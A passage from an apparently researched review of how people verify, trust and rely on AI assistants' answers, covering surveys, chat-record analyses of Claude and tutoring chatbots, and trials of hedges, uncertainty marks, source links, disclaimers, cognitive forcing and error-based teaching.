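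The 38% who said they always verify output is probably too high a figure, because some of them also said they relied uncritically on ChatGPT's summaries. The survey answers can be partly compared with behaviour in *The Decision to Verify*, the experiment in which people could search the web. There, 41% visited an ordinary website for all six questions, which is close to the 38%, but 32% visited one for none, almost three times the 11% who said they never check. This doesn't mean that people misreport their habits, since those who check selectively might not bother to check quiz questions in an experiment.

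Differences in wording matter at least as much. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content. In the Melbourne survey, half regularly engaged critically with it. The knowledge workers surveyed by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon reported thinking critically in 59% of their tasks. These figures are all compatible with a lot of unchecked use, but none is precise enough to show whether checking is becoming more or less common.

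### The errors people remember

Most users know that assistants make mistakes. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% were unsure. Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci (2025), in *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning*, surveyed 776 people in Germany in February 2025. Of the 678 who used assistants for everyday learning, more than nine in ten used ChatGPT, and 68% picked misinformation from a list as a challenge they had faced.

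People can only report the errors they noticed. If everyday users notice 15% of errors, the rate at which Tiffany Li's statistics learners reported them, the share who have noticed at least one after meeting *n* of them is

$$1-(1-0.15)^n$$

For *n* = 7, this is 68%. The two surveys' results are therefore consistent both with everyone having met seven errors and missed about six of them, and with 68% of people having met one error and noticed it. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents recognised the problem: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

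In total, 56% of employees and roughly two-thirds of students told Gillespie and colleagues that they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures have the same limitation, since someone who never discovered a mistake would have answered "never".

Knowing about errors has a mixed effect on trust. About half of Ryser and colleagues' respondents (49%) said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small fall and 31% a large one. Unchanged trust isn't necessarily misplaced, because some people had been sceptical from the start. The 31% is also hard to interpret, because the survey showed people an example of a hallucination, and some who hadn't known about the problem lost trust when they saw it. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

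Jones and colleagues' students had good reason to lose trust in a bad assistant, because feedback showed them every error. In everyday use, errors are scattered among useful answers and often nobody points them out, so it makes sense that trust falls less.

Use seems to fall even less. Only two of Ryser and colleagues' respondents reported using ChatGPT less as a supporting tool, though others went back to Google for facts. Gillespie and colleagues compared surveys from 2022 and 2024 in 17 countries and found that employees' average trust in AI at work had fallen from 4.5 to 4.3 while their use of it had grown. The two surveys involved different people, so they can't show whether the people who lost trust were the ones who increased their use.

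Terzimehić and colleagues asked another 83 people, who used assistants for other things, why they didn't use them for learning. Fifty-two (63%) cited doubts about accuracy, close to the 68% of learners who reported problems with misinformation. The questions were different, but evidently many people who know about the errors keep learning with assistants. Their reasons resemble those of the graduate students who doubted AI but used it heavily: 84% valued instant access to information, and 78% valued help at any hour. Terzimehić and colleagues compare this to "having a tutor on call, albeit one that sometimes lies to you". The survey may exaggerate learners' tolerance of errors, because anyone who gave up learning with an assistant after a bad error would not be among the 678.

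### What makes people check

A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said that whether they checked an answer depended on what might happen if it was wrong. They would verify something for a university essay but not a piece of trivia. The rational account of deferring predicts this behaviour, and it agrees with the effect of pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. But in the film experiments, stakes did little to make people with AI suspend judgement. People may check important answers more often, as they say, and still leave many of them unchecked.

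Others checked when an answer looked strange. One respondent verified answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Some of Li's statistics learners described a similar rule. Following it takes little effort and catches obvious errors, but it is little help to a beginner.

Respondents disagreed about what to do when they didn't know enough to judge an answer. One said they were more likely to verify an answer when they were less able to assess it from their own knowledge. That is sensible, but the few people who explained why they didn't verify answers mostly seemed to lack knowledge too. One of them had thought that "ChatGPT was reputable".

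Even people whose task is to find errors can miss them. In *Plausibility as Failure*, three researchers evaluated four assistants' answers to 23 prompts, 92 answers in all, over three rounds in 2025. The assistants included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last round included questions about things that didn't exist, such as a new UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed the changes UNESCO had made, as if comparing a real charter with an earlier version. None of the evaluators reported this contradiction.

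The evaluators tended to treat long answers and many references as signs of quality, much as readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations. One evaluator marked down a clear and complete answer for being "too brief". Judging by length can therefore lead people to rely too little on short correct answers as well as too much on long wrong ones.

The paper concludes that evaluators relied more on such surface cues as the tasks became denser. This fits the theory that mental load leaves less attention for checking, and the evaluators reported feeling overloaded. But the researchers changed the prompts and rating forms between rounds and didn't count how often each evaluator used a cue. They also cut the prompts from ten to six and simplified the last form, which should have made the work easier. With only three evaluators, all from the research team, the study offers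 useful examples but can't show how common the behaviour is or that denser tasks caused it.

### Polished output in chat records

Chat records avoid the problem of faulty memory because they contain what people typed. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 9,830 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in January 2026. The tool looked for 11 behaviours that the researchers associate with skilled use. In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code. The table shows how those conversations differed from the rest.

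| What the user did | Difference when Claude made an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

Users gave more instructions when they wanted a finished product, but they questioned the result less. The differences in questioning are small but unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large. Users may think work that looks finished does not need checking, which would agree with the Radboud study of eloquent and curt chatbots.

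Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations. Accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app. Users may also have checked the result outside the chat, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Artifacts are probably easier to test this way than explanations, so the chat records could show less checking when people were doing more. An experiment that randomly varied only a document's polish would be better evidence. The records also can't show whether users questioned the right things, because the researchers didn't determine which of Claude's outputs contained errors.

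Users who refined their requests over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. Anthropic recommends longer conversations partly for this reason, but notes that the data are correlational. Part of the link may also arise because asking Claude to justify an answer is itself a way of continuing the conversation. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out people who asked one question and left with the answer, as students who copy answers without checking them may often do.

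### How students respond to a tutor's guidance

Designers of AI tutors often try to make students think by having the tutor give hints and ask questions before it reveals an answer, a method called *scaffolding*. This could also help students catch the tutor's errors, because a student who attempts a step has something to compare with the tutor's version. Chat records suggest that many students skip the attempt.

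Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, analysed 9,490 tutoring chats. Only about 2,800 came from students using chatbots in real courses or on learning platforms. The rest came from collections that researchers use to test AI tutors, and in many of those a language model played the student. GPT-5-mini scored each exchange for how much guidance the tutor gave, from 1 to 5, and how far the student followed it, from −1 to 1. These are the average scores for the chats with real students:

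| Tutor | Chats | Guidance | Student followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human maths tutors | 1,971 | 3.0 | 0.76 |
| Khan Academy's maths chatbot | 162 | 4.1 | 0.68 |
| English writing chatbot | 417 | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| University science and engineering chatbot | 422 | 2.9 | 0.30 |
| General chatbot for a computing course | 1,732 | 1.7 | −0.02 |
| University maths chatbot | 82 | 1.4 | −0.07 |

The human tutors and the science and engineering chatbot gave similar amounts of guidance, but students followed the human tutors much more. Neagu and colleagues suggest that a student may feel rude ignoring a person, while ignoring a chatbot has no social consequences. However, the human tutors taught school pupils and set the agenda, while the chatbot's users were university students who decided what to ask. The Khan Academy chats were selected as good examples, so their high score isn't typical.

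Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, studied 500 conversations from four university courses. They classified 92% of the conversations with an unrestricted chatbot as seeking answers, compared with 66.5% of those with chatbots designed to guide students. Some of this answer-seeking was harmless, because one of the guided chatbots was a quiz tool for exam practice, and students who asked it for questions and feedback were using it as intended.

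Biochemistry students resisted guidance more when they used a stricter chatbot. Their first chatbot would give answers when pressed, and a later one was supposed to keep asking questions until they showed understanding. On a scale from 0 to 1, their resistance rose from 0.16 to 0.33. Tiredness and exam pressure may explain some of the increase, because students used the second chatbot later in the semester and almost 60% of that use took place in a single exam week.

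Kobler and colleagues also report that students ignored guidance 49% of the time and directly demanded an answer 18% of the time. These figures are difficult to reconcile with their resistance scores. Their formula counts a demand as 1 and ignored guidance as 0.5, which would give

$$0.183+0.5\times 0.490\approx 0.43$$

But the average score was only about 0.22. The percentages may describe only the cases where students didn't follow the guidance, which would make resistance much less common than it sounds. The automatic scoring also had weaknesses. For the quiz tool, it flagged 72% of conversations as depending on assignment questions, while human readers flagged only 7%.

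The two studies are not fully independent because both draw on the computing course, which supplied most of Neagu and colleagues' chats from real chatbots. The records still help us judge which experiments resemble everyday study. Students who mainly seek answers are more like Li's statistics learners, who could ask the chatbot first, than like the learners in the maths experiment, who got feedback only after an attempt.

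Neagu and colleagues point out that ignoring guidance is not always bad, because a student may know what help they need. Their measure also gives a high score to a student who follows a false hint, and could give a low score to one who drops the tutor's question to pursue a suspected mistake. A high score can therefore reflect either good study habits or overreliance.

Researchers could separate the two by having experts mark the errors in existing chats and then examining what students typed next. The computing course's records are public, so they would not need a new classroom study. This method would still miss students who checked a textbook or another website without mentioning it. To include them, researchers would need volunteers willing to share their browsing history along with their chats.

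## Trials of changes to the interface

Chat records suggest that many students don't question an assistant unless something prompts them to. Designers can build prompts into the interface, such as statements of uncertainty, marks on the less reliable parts of a reply, links to sources, warnings, or a rule that students must give their own answer before seeing the assistant's. Researchers have tested all of these, mostly with adults who answered a few questions online.

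A useful change does more than make people suspicious of everything, as Learner B was. It widens the gap between the share of right answers that people accept, *H*, and the share of wrong ones, *F*. When people simply accept or reject each answer, the AUC depends only on this gap:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1+H-F}{2}$$

An interface that lowers both shares by ten points leaves the AUC where it was.

### Constant doubt and shorter replies

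In their 2026 follow-up study, Li and colleagues tried two changes to a tutoring chatbot. One version always expressed uncertainty, and another gave shorter replies. As in their first study, they compared learners in a quasi-experiment.

A constant signal of doubt made learners less likely to adopt the tutor's wrong answers, but it had mixed effects on learning, perhaps because learners who give up on the tutor also lose its correct explanations. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the signal more credible and keep learners working on the material when they stop using the chatbot.

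If an assistant hedges every reply, students can't use the hedges to tell which replies are wrong, just as they can't use fluency when every reply is fluent. Suppose an assistant gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and hedges on 9 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. Then 40% of the 15 hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 5% of the other 85. A student who looks up only the hedged answers finds 6 of the 10 errors. If the assistant hedged on all 100 answers, only 10% of the hedged answers would be wrong, and the hedges wouldn't help the student choose which ones to look up.

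Expressing constant doubt may still correct a student who thought the assistant never made mistakes, or remind one who knew it did but had stopped thinking about it. It can even help students tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but only if it prompts them to use knowledge they already have.

An earlier experiment suggests that the form of the hedge matters too. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people answered medical questions with the help of a language model. When the model expressed uncertainty, they relied less on its wrong answers and got more questions right. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" worked better than impersonal statements of uncertainty. The rise in accuracy suggests that people did not simply become more suspicious of every answer, although distrusting every answer would also raise accuracy if the assistant were wrong often enough.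 Steyvers and colleagues' simulation also suggests that hedges help when they match the model's confidence.

In Li and colleagues' study, shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy. In an invented example, a tutor writes that normal distributions are symmetric, that this distribution is symmetric, and that it is therefore normal. A learner can see without looking anything up that the conclusion doesn't follow, and can see it more easily when the reply is short.

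A learner who doesn't already know a definition has to look elsewhere to find out that the assistant's version is false, and the shorter replies did not make learners use other resources more. Shorter replies therefore seem to make arguments easier to check without giving learners a reason to check facts.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A long reply can contain both well-known facts and guesses, so a single hedge for the whole reply may be too crude. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show which parts are uncertain. They gave each of 192 people with degrees but no medical job eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the reply or search the web before deciding.

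The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole reply. The third saw the reply broken down into a diagram of its central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last saw the reply with uncertain words highlighted in red, darker for greater uncertainty.

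The scores for words came from the probabilities the model used to generate them. A model often writes a long word in several pieces. If the pieces have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>k</sub>, the word's uncertainty is

$$u=1-(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_k)^{1/k}$$

For a word in three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, this gives an uncertainty of about 29%. The score measures the model's uncertainty about which word to write, not the probability that the statement is false. A word in a true sentence might get a high score because "usually" and "often" were about equally probable, while a wrong dose might get a low one.

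| Uncertainty shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 0.66 |
| For the whole reply | 77% | 55% | 0.61 |
| For each argument | 82% | 52% | 0.65 |
| For each word | 89% | 57% | 0.66 |

None of the marks helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Marking words made people agree with the model more often (73% compared with 67%), by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. Perhaps people who saw a few red words assumed the rest of the text was correct. The lower AUC for the single score could easily be due to chance, since the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

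People who saw the diagram of arguments searched the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and were less likely to click on links (32% compared with 56%). One participant explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information." Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the reply from the diagram itself. Those people were also less confident in their own final answers, so the diagram seems to have made them less sure while giving them less reason to look elsewhere.

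Less checking didn't lower accuracy, perhaps because the checks caught few errors rather than because the diagram helped. The questions were hard to answer even with a search engine. One person reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

The trial tested marks that designers could readily produce, and better marks might have a larger effect. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reflect current practice, so they did not select replies with accurate scores, and models are often overconfident about wrong answers. The word scores came from the model's probabilities, whereas the others came from asking the model how uncertain it was, and each kind had its own display. The differences between groups may therefore depend on the source or appearance of the scores as well as on how finely they divided the reply.

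### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation could help readers catch errors by giving them something to check, or it could simply persuade them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from that of links to sources. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight two-option questions with the help of a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had GPT-4o write explanations justifying either the right or the wrong answer, and used the search engine Perplexity AI to find links to real, relevant pages.

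| Reply contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 0.45 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 0.48 |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 0.53 |
| All three | 80% | 77% | 0.52 |

When shown only the answer, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (they don't). Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study were not fooled to this extent.

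Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a good interface should. The six-point rise for right answers could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects is unlikely to be. Even so, the AUC was 0.53, which is barely better than guessing.

One reason the gain was small is that participants opened a link in only 26% of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link ended up right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who left the links closed and about 20% for those without links. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Although the linked pages tended to be accurate, most people who opened one when the assistant was wrong still ended up with the wrong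 answer.

Some participants also treated links as evidence without opening them. They wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers that had no sources. When the assistant was wrong, sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though fewer people accepted the error. The links in this trial were genuine and appeared equally often with right and wrong answers. An assistant that cites irrelevant or invented pages could make its answers seem more credible without helping people catch its errors.

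The trial also shows that people can miss contradictions within the reply itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, more than two-thirds of South Americans were said to live there, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't.

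The contradictions did help, but seven in ten people still accepted an answer that they could have refuted with a line of arithmetic. The researchers also compared different questions, instead of adding or removing contradictions within the same question. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them. Unlike a constant warning, a highlight would appear only where something was wrong. They did not test this, and none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so it is also unclear how many right answers people would reject because of the highlights.

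Another approach is to have the assistant argue against its own answer. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates and gave them difficult physics, chemistry and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The study had five groups of 25 people.

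| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.53 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.60 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.58 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.61 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning gave practically the same AUC, and people who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. The two-sided arguments differed from the other explanations in that people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers.

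That advantage is uncertain too. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, and chance would often produce a gap of seven points between two groups of that size. The same applies to the differences in AUC. Showing arguments on both sides deserves a larger trial, because it gives beginners objections they might not have thought of. When people said they didn't know how to solve a problem, they judged 57% of answers correctly with arguments on both sides, compared with 51% with only the argument in favor of the answer and 47% with no explanation.

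People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to which one to show. They found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, although another model had written those arguments afterwards. They found the actual reasoning helpful 57% of the time. When they found the reasoning helpful, they judged 87% of the answers to be correct, although half the answers in the set were wrong.

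### Warnings and disclaimers

A general warning is the easiest change to make, and many assistants already carry one. Like constant doubt, it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones, but in one experiment it helped people detect errors. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 Americans 18 answers each to general-knowledge questions, all written by GPT-3.5 in 2023. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle planted error and six an obvious one. For example, something white became "pale violet" in the subtle version and neon green in the obvious one. For half of the participants, every answer carried a label warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

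People who saw the warning rated the false answers as less accurate, by 0.16 points out of 5 for subtle errors and 0.26 for obvious ones. Their ratings of true answers didn't change. They identified 32% of the subtle errors, compared with 25% without the warning, and 57% of the obvious ones, compared with 48%.

Since the warning was the same on every answer, the improvement must have come from what people already knew or could work out. When asked why they had judged something false, participants mentioned logical errors, a lack of common sense, and claims they couldn't verify. Nahar and colleagues point out that motivation can't help people detect errors if they lack the ability or knowledge to do so. A warning may therefore help a student less in an unfamiliar subject. Even these readers missed more than two-thirds of the subtle errors, and the warning did not make them less likely to "like"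 or share false answers.

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, reports a classroom trial of disclaimers in spring 2024 with 199 computer science students at a Canadian university. Working alone, the students first answered a hard question about database locking (the rules that stop simultaneous users from interfering with each other's changes). They then revised their answers with help from a GPT-4 tutor, whose errors occurred naturally. For about half of the students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy.

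The tutor often gave poor advice on this question. On average, students lost 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising their answers, while their confidence rose by almost one point out of 7. Students who saw the disclaimers lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others. If disclaimers had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not firm.

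The trial also can't show whether disclaimers helped students recognise bad advice, because the advice was so poor that anything that made students keep their first answers would have protected their marks. Students who saw disclaimers changed slightly fewer of their answers, though that difference could easily be due to chance. They also wrote longer messages to the tutor (an average of 26 words, compared with 22), perhaps because they were explaining their questions more carefully.

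A disclaimer did not significantly change how much people trusted an AI assistant in a German experiment with 508 adults. The participants read a chat in which the assistant answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read that the assistant's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. This half rated the assistant about as trustworthy, and its information about as credible, as the other half did.

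The placement of the disclaimers may explain part of the contrast. The classroom tutor repeated its disclaimer in every reply, while students were deciding whether to change an answer. The sunscreen notice appeared once, before the chat, and 55% of participants failed a question about whether they had received information on the assistant's data sources. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because the results were similar when the researchers excluded the participants who failed that question.

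The classroom result is also about marks, while the sunscreen result is about opinions of an assistant and its information. The classroom disclaimers had no significant effect on students' ratings of trust either, so the results match on the outcome that both studies measured. Everything the sunscreen assistant wrote was correct, so a fall in credibility would have been undesirable. Nahar and colleagues' warning also left ratings of true answers unchanged. The sunscreen experiment is therefore good evidence that a generic notice does little to change people's attitudes, but it can't show whether the notice would have helped them catch an error.

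Bo, Kumar and colleagues also tested the effect of telling students about the tutor's design. Some students saw the full hidden instructions for the tutor's behaviour, and others saw a summary of its goals or an unrelated text. Neither the instructions nor the summary protected students' marks. Students who saw the full instructions gained less confidence from the tutor's bad advice, a modest benefit, and more often rephrased the question in their own words before asking it.

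Many students wanted a reliable tutor, or at least one that cited the textbook or other course material. One wanted the tutor to be responsible if its information turned out to be wrong in an exam. A disclaimer leaves the checking to the student, and Bo, Kumar and colleagues warn that its effect may wear off.

### Making people answer first

An interface can also require people to think before they see or accept a recommendation, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*. Common methods are to delay the recommendation or to ask people to commit to their own answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing on an AI decision aid before ChatGPT existed. It reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations more than simply explaining the recommendations did.

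However, people tended to trust and like the designs less when they performed better with them. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people with this trait were somewhat better at resisting false arguments. A rule that forces students to pause can't ensure that they use the time to think.

Answering first gives learners something to compare with the assistant's reply, but it doesn't ensure that they keep a right answer. In the classroom trial, all the students answered the question before consulting the tutor, and consulting it still lowered their marks on average.

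Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested what other interface changes add when people have already given their own answer. They gave 400 people two difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again, with a bonus for accuracy both times. The advice came in one of four forms: unchanged, with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or as hints that left people to work out the answer.

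The jars show why researchers need to know a person's first answer before they can classify advice as good or bad. One jar held 403 chickpeas. Advice of 300 is wrong, but it improves on a guess of 150 and makes a guess of 390 worse. A common measure of how much the advice influences someone is

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

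A person who guesses 150, receives advice of 300 and moves to 225 has given the advice a weight of 75/150, or 0.5. The same weight would take a person who guessed 390 down to 345. Appropriate reliance requires people to give advice more weight when it is better than their own answer, which a uniform rule such as "always meet the assistant halfway" can't achieve.

The changes reduced overreliance mostly by making people rely less on the advice in general, so they also lost useful help. Highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on reliance, and people had a worse opinion of the advice. Hints made people better on both tasks at keeping to their own judgement when they should, but took significantly more time.

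Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the assistant, and only on the reasoning questions. Testing three changes on two tasks gives six comparisons. If none of the changes worked and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or 26%. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. However, Nahar and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a warning can help people who can reason about the answer.

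In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they chose wrongly between their own answer and the assistant's than after they chose correctly. They had no feedback to correct this. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, pay and feedback together raised the AUC by more than any interface change whose effect on the AUC can be calculated from the published results of the trials above.

Few of these trials measured learning. Bo, Kumar and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Kumar and others in which explanations from GPT-4 helped students learn, especially if they had tried the problem first. That is a reason to ask students to try a problem first, even if doing so doesn't help them catch errors.

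The table below gives each result relative to the same trial without the change. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance, and a blank means there is no separate measurement.

| Change | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt in every reply | Fewer | | Mixed |
| Shorter replies | Fewer where the error was a logical fallacy | | |
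| First-person hedges | Fewer | | |
| Uncertainty score for the whole reply | 52% → 55%* | 83% → 77%* | |
| Uncertainty score for each argument | 52% → 52%* | 83% → 82%* | |
| Uncertainty marked on each word | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% | |
| Explanation for the answer | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% | |
| Links to sources | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73%* | |
| Arguments for and against | 54% → 47%* | 60% → 68%* | |
| Warning label on every answer | Fewer | No clear change | |
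| Disclaimer in every tutor reply | Possibly fewer | | |
| Cognitive forcing | Fewer | | |
| Hints in place of an answer | Fewer | Tended to fall | |

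## Trials of teaching methods

A student who switches to another assistant loses the first one's warnings and highlights but keeps what they have learned. Researchers have therefore tested ways to prepare students for errors, including practice on wrong solutions, methods that make students think before they get an answer, and lessons about how AI works. Most of these trials measured learning, attitudes or how students used an assistant. Few measured whether students then accepted fewer wrong answers, and the results of those that did are mostly discouraging.

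### Practice on deliberate mistakes

An *erroneous worked example* is a step-by-step solution with at least one mistake in it, which students usually have to find, explain and correct. Suppose a shop raises the price of an £80 jacket by 20% and later cuts it by 20%. The flawed solution reads: "The changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel out, and the jacket costs £80 again." A teacher might lead students to the flaw with these prompts:

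1. What does the jacket cost after the rise? (£96.)
2. Which price does the shop take 20% off? (£96, so the cut is £19.20.)
3. What does the jacket cost now? (£76.80.)
4. Why did it seem that the changes would cancel out? (Both are 20%, but the second is 20% of a higher price.)

The first three prompts need only arithmetic, so even a student who believed the solution will arrive at a price that contradicts it. The fourth makes the student put the misconception into words, which may help with other problems. A rise and a cut by the same fraction *r* multiply any price by

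$$(1+r)(1-r)=1-r^2$$

so the final price is always lower than the original.

Researchers were studying this kind of practice before AI assistants existed. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or ordinary problem-solving. On average, erroneous examples improved learning by 0.136 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. They helped more when students had to explain the error or received an explanation of it, so the prompts in the jacket example matter as much as the mistake.

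For comparison, *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations for worked examples in general. The two figures measure different effects, because many studies of erroneous examples compare them with correct ones, which already help students learn.

These experiments measured how well students learned the subject. Students who are asked to find a mistake also know that there is one, whereas an assistant gives wrong answers among right ones without warning. Practice might still help by giving students knowledge that conflicts with a later error, but having that knowledge doesn't mean they will notice the error.

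Nagashima, Hladký and Rief cite this research in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* and ask how to get learners to engage critically with a tutor that may be wrong. Their trial tested a warning rather than practice on errors. In autumn 2025, 252 seventh-grade pupils in Tokyo solved pairs of linear equations with help from a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some pupils read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance, while the others read only that they should pay careful attention to its messages. Maddox's hints came from fixed rules and contained no errors.

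The pupils who were warned about the tutor asked it for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 in the other group. Error rates and time per step did not differ significantly between the groups. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned pupils may have wanted to clarify advice they doubted, or may have become less sure of themselves. If the tutor had made mistakes, asking for more hints could have exposed them to more errors. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the trial can't show whether the extra hints helped them learn.

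### Explaining an answer and working towards one

Another approach is to stop the assistant from doing all the work. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested a system called Deep3, which ran on the model Llama 4 Maverick. They randomly assigned 85 people aged 19 to 27, mostly students at European universities, to a standard chatbot or to one of three modes:

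- In **future-self explanations**, the assistant gave an answer, asked the participant to explain it in their own words, and then responded to the explanation.
- In **contrastive learning**, it raised counterarguments and plausible wrong alternatives, with questions that the participant could skip.
- In **guided hints**, it led the participant through the problem step by step and withheld the solution unless they pressed a button for it.

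Each participant spent a few minutes learning an academic concept and up to 15 minutes on a logic puzzle about weighing coins. After each task they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, and a researcher graded their answer. They also rated their workload, including frustration and mental effort. The table shows how much better each group's grades were than the standard chatbot group's, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

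| Mode | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Future-self explanations | 0.74* | 0.70* |
| Contrastive learning | 0.32* | 0.74* |
| Guided hints | 0.56* | 1.14 |

The clearest result is that guided hints helped on the puzzle. The hints group scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on average than the standard group. If grades follow a bell curve, a random member of the hints group would outscore a random member of the standard group about 79% of the time. Participants rarely pressed the hint or solution buttons, so most of the guidance came through the conversation.

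We can't be sure that the guidance caused the whole benefit. All three Deep3 modes gave shorter replies than the standard chatbot and offered summaries and quizzes, which it lacked. Quizzes alone can help people learn. Time on the task is another possible explanation. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that the future-self group finished the concept task faster than the standard group, but the sign of their test statistic suggests that the future-self group took longer.

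The future-self group had the closest match between felt and actual understanding. We can compare the two on a scale from 0 to 100%, counting a self-rating of 1 as 0% and 5 as 100%. On the concept task, the standard group's average self-rating of 4.65 becomes 91%, and its average grade of 1.90 out of 3 becomes 63%. The future-self group's figures are 83% and 79%, so its gap is 4 points, compared with 28 for the standard group. However, a grade and a self-rating don't measure exactly the same thing, and the paper doesn't test whether the gaps differ by more than chance.

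Eleftheriou and colleagues call this an "underconfidence effect" because the future-self group rated its understanding lowest. By this calculation, though, the group was still slightly overconfident, so its lower self-rating was an improvement.

Nobody planted errors in Deep3, so the trial can't show whether any mode would help students catch them. Explaining an answer back tests only whether the student understands the assistant, so somebody or something else has to check whether the assistant is right. If the assistant wrongly teaches that equal percentage changes cancel out, a student can repeat this accurately, and the assistant may well approve the explanation.

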